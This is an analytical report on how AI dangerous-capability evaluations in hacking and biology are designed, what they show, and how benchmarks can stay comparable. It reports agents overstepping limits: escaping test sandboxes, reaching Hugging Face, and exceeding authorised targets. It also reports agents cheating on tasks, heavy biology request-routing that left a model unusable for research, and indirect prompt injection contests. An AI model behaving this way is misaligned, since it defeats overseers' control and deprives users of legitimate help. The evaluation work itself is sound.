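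The best evidence on novices comes from the think tank RAND. In an earlier trial, its researchers gave novices and more technical people up to eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking tasks in which players recover a hidden string. Chatbots from August 2025 did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

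For tasks like these, the 2025 judgement that AI doesn't let novices complete an attack is out of date. Agents no longer need an expert to set them up, one of the developments Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said to watch for. The RAND result has some weaknesses. The researchers ran the agent themselves, did not repeat the trial with novices, and used machines that nobody was defending. They also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's earlier work on the same target, so some of the times and costs may be too low.

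### What Mythos changed

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, and sceptics accused it of exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence two months later.

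Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities an attacker needs. One is finding a vulnerability, a weakness in software. The other is developing an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the software do something its owner never authorised.

There is strong evidence of a jump in exploit capabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and because many of the benchmarks were too near saturation to show a large difference.

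No unsaturated benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws people were finding in practice. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running it. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased.

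The most informative case is curl, a widely used code library whose maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. But he was judging a single, heavily audited project, where any tool would have little left to find.

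Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that it was unclear how much Mythos Preview improved on them in practice. Mythos Preview did seem better at judging how serious a flaw was, and it raised fewer false alarms, partly because it could check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit. This saves human reviewers a lot of time.

The phishing argument also applies here, but it leads to a different conclusion. If AI could already find many flaws but rarely turn them into working exploits, writing exploits was probably the bottleneck. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. Epoch AI expects that if such a model were widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

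### From staged puzzles to whole networks

Early tests consisted of questions about hacking or one short puzzle. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI moved from probing chatbots to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

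Other benchmarks use real vulnerabilities that someone has already found and fixed. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507, and the model has to make the flawed program crash. These tasks are closer to real work than puzzles are, but the fixes and sometimes the exploits are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in a browser component, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a new version built on flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Memorisation may explain part of the fall, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. The scoring may differ too, since the original test gives credit for partial progress and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success. Whatever the cause, the two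 models looked much closer on the old test than on the new one.

Tests of whole attacks use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to find its own way to a goal. AISI built a 32-step range that imitates a company network and a seven-step range that imitates an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time the testers multiplied the amount of computing the models could use, with no sign of levelling off. A score on a range therefore depends on how much computing the tester allowed, and an attacker who uses more may get further than the score suggests.

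Long attacks are harder than their separate steps because errors accumulate. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, the steps are independent, and it can't retry. It would finish a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it would finish about half the time. So a small improvement on single tasks can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does. Real agents can retry and find other routes, so these numbers are only illustrative.

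Reflection's model Beam solved between 43% and 60% of single tasks in Irregular's private tests, depending on the category, but completed none of the longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular judged that the model did not materially change the threat (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Mythos Preview completed 29% of runs on CyScenarioBench, and GPT-6 Astra later completed 59%.

David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, which sells continuous AI red-teaming, told Axios that the firm's agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). He said that by the end of 2025 Armadin considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin gains business if customers distrust the alternatives, and its agents had extra training and help from human experts. His verdict was roughly right about the strongest systems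 at that time, but newer public tests left more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42% of the time on ExploitGym, which has 898 real vulnerabilities, and the test's builders estimate that 60 to 70% is possible.

### Irregular's real systems

In June 2026 Irregular introduced *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark that uses real phones, databases, web services and other software, with most of their normal defences in place. In most challenges nobody has planted a flaw, and the model gets no hint about where to look. Each challenge specifies the system under attack, the objective (such as reading a protected file), and the access, tools and budget the model starts with. The model can choose any route, and it succeeds if it recovers a hidden value it could only have reached by achieving the objective.

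This makes it possible to test how well models find new flaws, a skill for which Epoch AI had found no unsaturated benchmark. But it's hard to know the difficulty of a challenge that nobody knows how to solve, so Irregular predicts it from features such as the system's complexity and how closely experts have already examined it. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. After the run, automated checks and experts examine what the model did. The model gets separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a real vulnerability without reaching the objective.

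Real systems also change, and a flaw stops being new once somebody publishes it. Irregular therefore freezes each version of the benchmark as a dated snapshot and compares only models tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved an Elite challenge. The other bands are less reassuring about the predictions of difficulty:

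| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this could be chance, but the difficulty labels don't yet rank the challenges well. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both attempted the same challenges.

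A list of newly found flaws can also mislead by making an existing ability look new, unless older models are tested for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol found several flaws in an earlier run, some of them potentially serious. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success.

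Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted benchmarks to measure cost, among other things, because cheap attacks attract more attackers. Some newer work does this. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) adds the price of a model's computing and tools to scores on security tasks. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than its predecessor's, assuming the same price per unit of text.

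### Tests without defenders

It is unclear how well these models do against strong defences. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In one case the model took over part of a browser, but a protection that would normally have contained the damage had been switched off for the test. OpenAI, by contrast, says expert-led assessments found that the model could run its own code in hardened browsers and gain higher privileges on hardened operating systems. The two may be using "hardened" differently. OpenAI's finding deserves more weight as evidence of what is possible, because a single success shows that the model has an ability even if other attempts fail.

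Hardened software is only part of a defence, because real companies also have staff and monitoring systems that may notice an intruder and respond. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not establish whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Irregular may later add challenges in which the model has to avoid setting off alarms.

More realistic tests also create risks. Slater told Axios that agents under test increasingly try to escape their isolated environments, and OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

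Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and fight back. AI also helps defenders, and a test with only an attacker leaves this out. But these tests are much more complex and expensive, and the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that fails against an excellent security team might still succeed against a small hospital with one overworked technician.

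## What can biology tests settle about weapons risk?

Biological attacks, unlike hacking, are too rare for developers to check test scores against real cases, so they have to judge the danger from tests of knowledge, planning and laboratory work.

A model's failure on these tests is reassuring, but a pass settles little, as was true of the simple biology quizzes that developers once relied on. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls this a "weird one-directionality" and describes an imaginary company that keeps making its tests harder. A model that knows obscure facts about viruses may not be able to work out why an experiment failed. Even if it can help a trained biologist do so, a beginner may still not know what to ask it or may lack the skill to follow its advice. And a beginner who completes a few laboratory exercises with its help is still a long way from making a weapon.

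Failing a virology quiz is stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing is evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being able to guide a beginner to a weapon, and that 95% of models with that ability would pass the quiz, as would half of those without it. Failing would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%, while passing would raise it only to about 17%.

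### Three common tests

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, reviews what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests by June 2025. Four had released no information on whether they ran any. Among the others, question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

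| Test | Questions | Human baseline | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments, often with images | 22.1%, from virologists with internet access working in their own specialities | Best score 43.8% (OpenAI's o3) | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1), 59% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| LAB-Bench (selected parts) | Multiple-choice questions on general research tasks, such as spotting errors in a procedure or reading a figure | Biology experts, whom leading models had overtaken | Largely saturated | Not among Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 |
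| WMDP | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions on hazardous knowledge, all multiple-choice | Experts, whom leading models had overtaken | Largely saturated | Not among Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 |

LAB-Bench and WMDP saturated early because they were easier and further from the real task. LAB-Bench draws on published biology. In one part, the model must find mistakes inserted into public procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct versions. WMDP's questions resemble a textbook quiz, perhaps because it was built mainly to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. VCT aims for questions that depend on practical know-how and that nobody could answer by searching the web. Ho and Berg considered it by far the most informative of the three.

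Companies have been slow to drop saturated tests. Anthropic was still reporting part of LAB-Bench for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that VCT was saturated, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg disagreed, since the best score was still far from perfect. Both had a point, because once models beat the experts, a developer can no longer use the test to rule out expert-level help, but the test can still show which model is better.

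By September 2026, it was hard to rank Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 by their VCT scores, because their order changed when Anthropic updated the software that runs the test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. On the new one, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. The scores may be levelling off below 100% because some questions are so specialised that experts disagree about the answers, but this is only a guess.

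Other companies' models have shown similar results. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind VCT, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that the model exceeded all of SecureBio's expert scores on fixed-question tests. Its results were strong but less conclusive on longer tasks that it had to carry out as an agent.

Models still have room to improve on harder tests. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether they can plan complete experiments in molecular cloning, a routine method of copying and joining DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It rarely lacked basic knowledge but made mistakes that an experienced biologist would have caught. Beginners would probably miss these mistakes, which is some reassurance. With ten attempts at each task, however, the model solved 36 of the 50 protocol development tasks, so someone able to recognise a good plan would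 get much more help from it.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The protections included filters against a narrow class of weapons-related content and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic had promised them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. It applied them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had this ability.

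Anthropic separates rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which can show that it is above one. Most of its tests were of the first kind because rule-in tests usually need trials with people. The results for Opus 4 pointed in different directions. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than two older Claude models. Biosecurity specialists who questioned it over three days saw substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. On two long virology tasks, where anything above 80% counted as ruling the danger in and anything below 50% as ruling it out, it scored 83% and 72%. (In September 2026 Mythos 5.1 was above 80% on both.)

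The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from Deloitte marked the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70. Every participant made at least one critical error.

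Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit. That was sensible with groups this small, because the ratio would have been 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%.

The upper threshold may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. If the marking scheme stopped at 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic did not publish its range.

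Anthropic also gave the threshold in another form, as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg inferred that this meant the gain divided by the assisted score:

raw uplift = (assisted − control) / assisted = 1 − control / assisted

This equals 0.8 when the assisted score is five times the control score, so it is the same threshold. Opus 4's raw uplift was 0.60, and with a control score of 25% and a maximum of 100%, no model could exceed 0.75. Ratios are awkward here because the better people do with the internet alone, the lower the maximum possible multiple. Setting the threshold as a gain in percentage points would make that problem easier to see.

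The faulty upper threshold probably did not affect the outcome, because Anthropic acted on the lower one. Ho and Berg found that the published tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, yet they thought Anthropic was largely justified. These views are compatible if the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Narrow filters inconvenience some biologists, and a company can relax them later. Anthropic would have needed much better evidence to justify halting development, and its tests could not have provided it.

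A provisional measure can last a long time, though. In September 2026 Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed essentially the same threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and it continued to treat its leading models as if they had. The drawbacks have also grown. In August 2026 Anthropic was still passing requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design from Claude Fable 5, its leading general-release model, to the weaker Opus 5. It acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

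The harder question for Anthropic now is whether its models could help well-resourced groups create new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for this, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### Skill and equipment

Sceptics about AI and biological weapons have two main objections to the evidence from written tests. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to put into words and mostly learned by practice. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble in secret. Ho and Berg accepted that companies' tests barely covered either.

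Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the first objection treats skills of very different difficulty as one. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to run a whole procedure correctly takes weeks to months and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and they cite the 7,500 students who enter the synthetic biology competition iGEM each year as evidence that beginners can acquire them. But most of these students have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weaker evidence about somebody working alone and in secret.

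As for equipment, Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. This is a good reply, but it makes the likely attacker someone who works in a laboratory, and such people usually have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial of complete beginners could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

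Automation may eventually weaken both objections. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. But people still built it, stocked it and dealt with some equipment failures, and its developers did not measure how much it would help a novice.

### Trials with novices

Researchers can test the tacit-knowledge objection by putting beginners in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial with eight people that found no uplift. But all the participants, including those without AI, did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge mattered less than many had thought, at least for basic procedures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026)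 lists another laboratory pilot, from 2025, with five people in each group. The AI group tended to do better, but the pilot was far too small to settle whether AI helped.

Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026. The laboratory trial, by the non-profit Active Site, is the one with 153 novices described earlier.

| | *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
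|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of computer-based problems, taking up to 13 hours |
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and others, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added during the trial | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the three core tasks | Accuracy with AI was 4.16 times that without |
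| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

On the computer-based problems, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The design had some weaknesses. The ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and a few people found some of the questions online.

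Active Site's trial was stricter. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval in the table is consistent with AI greatly reducing success, but also with a ratio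 of more than two and a half.

Other measures point to a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, the researchers decided to pool the tasks in a statistical model, and they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and probably did not triple their chances on a typical task.

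The results on tacit knowledge are mixed. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected beginners to find hard because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do the work teaches things that text can't.

Bad advice was also a problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for the cloning task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as asking for the right materials, of whom 12 finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people started their last attempt with the right materials and the right method. Counting only them,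 the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps already more able.

If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could prevent those failures even if people's lab skills didn't improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the earlier mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

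Active Site also provided the laboratory and split the work into separate, simplified tasks, so even a large effect would not have shown that a novice could build a weapon. Planned Obsolescence proposed a more convincing trial. Each participant would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI to guide them. Even then, the post notes, people might disagree about whether a success rate of 5% or 50% was enough to justify drastic action. Developers would need to decide what rate was enough before seeing the results.

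### Results that arrive late

A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out in that time, according to METR (2026). Preparing and running it took four people more than a year. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5.

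So the trial, which included Opus 4, came much too late for the decision about that model. It also did not show that the decision was wrong, because participants could switch between models from three companies, so the result does not isolate the effect of Opus 4, and it does not rule out a moderate effect. We can learn even less from it about the leading models of December 2026, which are about a year and a half newer.

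METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on every release. Skilled staff are harder to find than money for these trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and adding another model to an existing trial is cheap.

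This schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it doesn't suit models that people can download. Developers need evidence about those models before release, when they have time only for a smaller study. Before launching Beam, Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges a small sample and a significant outlier but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The data can't support that conclusion, because a small trial can miss a large effect and a comparison between two models doesn't show whether both are more useful than a web search.

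Safeguards also take time to build. METR points out that recent filters for weapons-related content probably took teams of engineers months, so a company that starts work only after a trial shows the danger would leave its model without safeguards for months more.

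## How can a benchmark be updated without losing comparability?

Suppose a developer runs the same 100 hacking tasks on its newest model every year. If the score rises from 50 to 70, the tasks haven't become easier, but the newer model may have seen the solutions in training. If the developer writes 100 new tasks instead, no model has seen them, but nobody knows whether they are as hard as the old ones, so the scores can't show a trend until someone works out how the two sets compare.

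### Few benchmarks are built to last

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) scored benchmarks on how well they guard against failure, meaning anything that could lead a user to a wrong or unsupported conclusion about a model. They read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks, about half of which test safety or bias, and listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 countermeasures. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, covers five qualities: comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity, which is whether a benchmark stays reliable over time.

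BenchRisk gives each failure a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, the worst case. Risk is severity times likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for the risk its builders remove. For example, developers might run a benchmark repeatedly until they learn how to beat it, and BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which BenchRisk counts as cutting the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a common-sense test without this restriction, earns none for this failure. BenchRisk then converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100.

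Half of the benchmarks scored 5 or less for longevity, and six scored zero. AILuminate scored 75, the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. The public version of ARC-AGI scored only 9. McGregor and colleagues think all the low-scoring benchmarks would last much longer if their builders kept more of each one confidential.

These scores depend on judgement. When five reviewers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 countermeasures. Some of the people who created BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate, and they started their list of failures from an earlier version of that test, which they acknowledge may favour early entries. A BenchRisk author also helped build another benchmark that scored zero for longevity, so the connection doesn't guarantee a high score. BenchRisk also scores precautions rather than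 how long a test actually lasts. McGregor and colleagues compared the two for seven benchmarks. ARC-AGI's private version did last longest, but they call the sample far too small for conclusions.

### Secrecy, replacement and retirement

Keeping items private is the easiest remedy for leaks, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are sensible or the marking is right. Private items also become less useful with repeated testing. Over four years of competitions, entrants ran about 10,000 evaluations on ARC-AGI, and its builders suspect that systems are now overfit to it, meaning that people have tuned them to its particular puzzles. And to test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the company not to keep them.

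Builders can also replace items on a schedule. If they swap 50 items in a 200-item test every three months, each item lasts a year and consecutive versions share 150 items. But replacing items takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of a 40-task test, the human baselines alone took 120 weeks of expert work. Replacing ten tasks a quarter would require another 120 weeks every year, which is more than two full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to write the tasks. Machine-written items could reduce this work, if they are good enough.

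New items can come from incident records and from threat intelligence, the reports that security firms and AI companies write about attackers. The cloned Joann shops, for instance, could become a task in which a model has to produce fifty working variations of a dummy shop and is scored on time and cost. Such items keep a benchmark close to real misuse, but they always come after the attackers' first success, and they miss misuse that people don't notice or report. A new kind of misuse has no past results on the old test, so it is better to score it separately than to mix it into the old score and call the result a trend.

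A builder should change a benchmark's version number whenever the items, the marking or the testing software changes. This takes almost no effort, and an update to software alone reversed the order of two Claude models on the virology test VCT. Readers also shouldn't have to infer from the scores that a test has changed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used a statistical rule to divide the benchmark results of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, into versions. The paper assumed that a test had changed whenever more than half of the models got a different score and the median change was at least one percentage point.

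Version numbers show which scores shouldn't be compared directly, but builders also need a rule for when to stop using a test. A builder could promise to drop a test from release decisions once the leading models' scores differ by no more than noise, or once models do clearly better on old items than on fresh ones of the same design. The builder should set this rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company could drop a test because the latest score was awkward. After retiring a test, the builder can also publish its private items, unless they are dangerous, so that outsiders can check the old scores.

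### Attacks from public contests

Safeguard tests need new attacks as well as new questions. Andy Zou of Gray Swan, an AI security company, argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests give a false sense of security because the attacks in them don't adapt. Gray Swan addresses this with the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules.

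*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one contest became a benchmark. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by taking up to nine successful ones for each pairing of model and scenario. It published the testing software but kept most of the attacks private.

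Contests produce attacks cheaply. This one had a prize pool of $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack. Gray Swan (2025) reports that a bigger contest with Britain's AI Security Institute paid out $171,800 for 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each. Neither figure includes the cost of staff or computing.

Success rates from different contests are hard to compare because a lower rate could reflect stronger safeguards or less skilled attackers. Dziemian and colleagues note that participants spread their effort unevenly and that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The attackers also change over time. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a knack for tricking chatbots. Attacks on agents take more technical skill, and Gray Swan's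 chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work.

Reusing the same attacks on every model removes that problem but creates a bias. Gray Swan chose attacks that had beaten the models of the time, so a later model will tend to look better than those models even if it is no more robust. Gray Swan also gives participating companies the attacks that worked on their own models, which helps them fix weaknesses but makes those attacks much less useful as a test. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new contests and update the benchmark every quarter.

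### Gray Swan's tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that combines several of these remedies. It has 17 benchmarks with private items, and its attacks come from 19 Arena contests. Each model gets one report with all its results, with 78 reports so far. A changelog records updates, and the prompt injection benchmark is already at version 2.0.

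Two of the benchmarks measure how often jailbreaks get help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% would give about an even chance of at least one success.

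Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these rankings. A Gray Swan sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers model developers evaluations, private red-teaming and safety training, and Kahn lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies Gray Swan helps. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But developers pay for some of the contests that supply attacks. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October contest.

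Some published results are unfavourable to customers. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result, 62.8%, in a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Subtler favours, such as choosing to build tests on which clients do well, would be harder to spot, and the private items add to the difficulty. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence of outside evaluators in general.

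A rival project from the same day leans more on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a set of attacks that the company developed itself. Other people can inspect the public tests, but developers can also train on them. Artificial Analysis plans later versions with subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks, so it will soon have to decide whether to rescore old models or start the trend again. (Gray Swan is one of the partners that supported the project's list of risks.)

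### Linking two versions

Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new exam every year, and one of their solutions is to keep some of the old questions. They call the shared questions anchor items. The usual mathematics for this is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model solves an item, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The slope a describes how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If a is 1, the formula can be turned round to find the gap between ability and difficulty from a success rate:

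θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose an old hacking test has 100 equally hard tasks, whose difficulty we set at 0. Its builders keep 30 tasks and replace the other 70. Model A takes the old version, and Model B, released a year later, takes the new one.

| | 30 shared tasks | 70 replaced tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old version | 15 solved | 35 solved | 50 |
| Model B, new version | 22 solved | 35 solved | 57 |

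The real gain from Model A to Model B is around 23 points, although their totals differ by only 7. Model A solved half of the old tasks, so its ability is 0. Model B solved 22 of the 30 shared tasks, which gives it an ability of ln(22/8), or about 1.0. Since Model B solved only half of the new tasks, their difficulty must also be about 1.0. Using these values, we can estimate that Model B would have solved about 73 tasks on the old version, and Model A only about 34 on the new one.

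This link is imprecise because it depends on only 30 tasks. The 95% interval for Model B's ability runs from about 0.2 to 1.8, so its score on the old version could be anywhere from 55 to 86. More shared tasks or results from more models would narrow the range.

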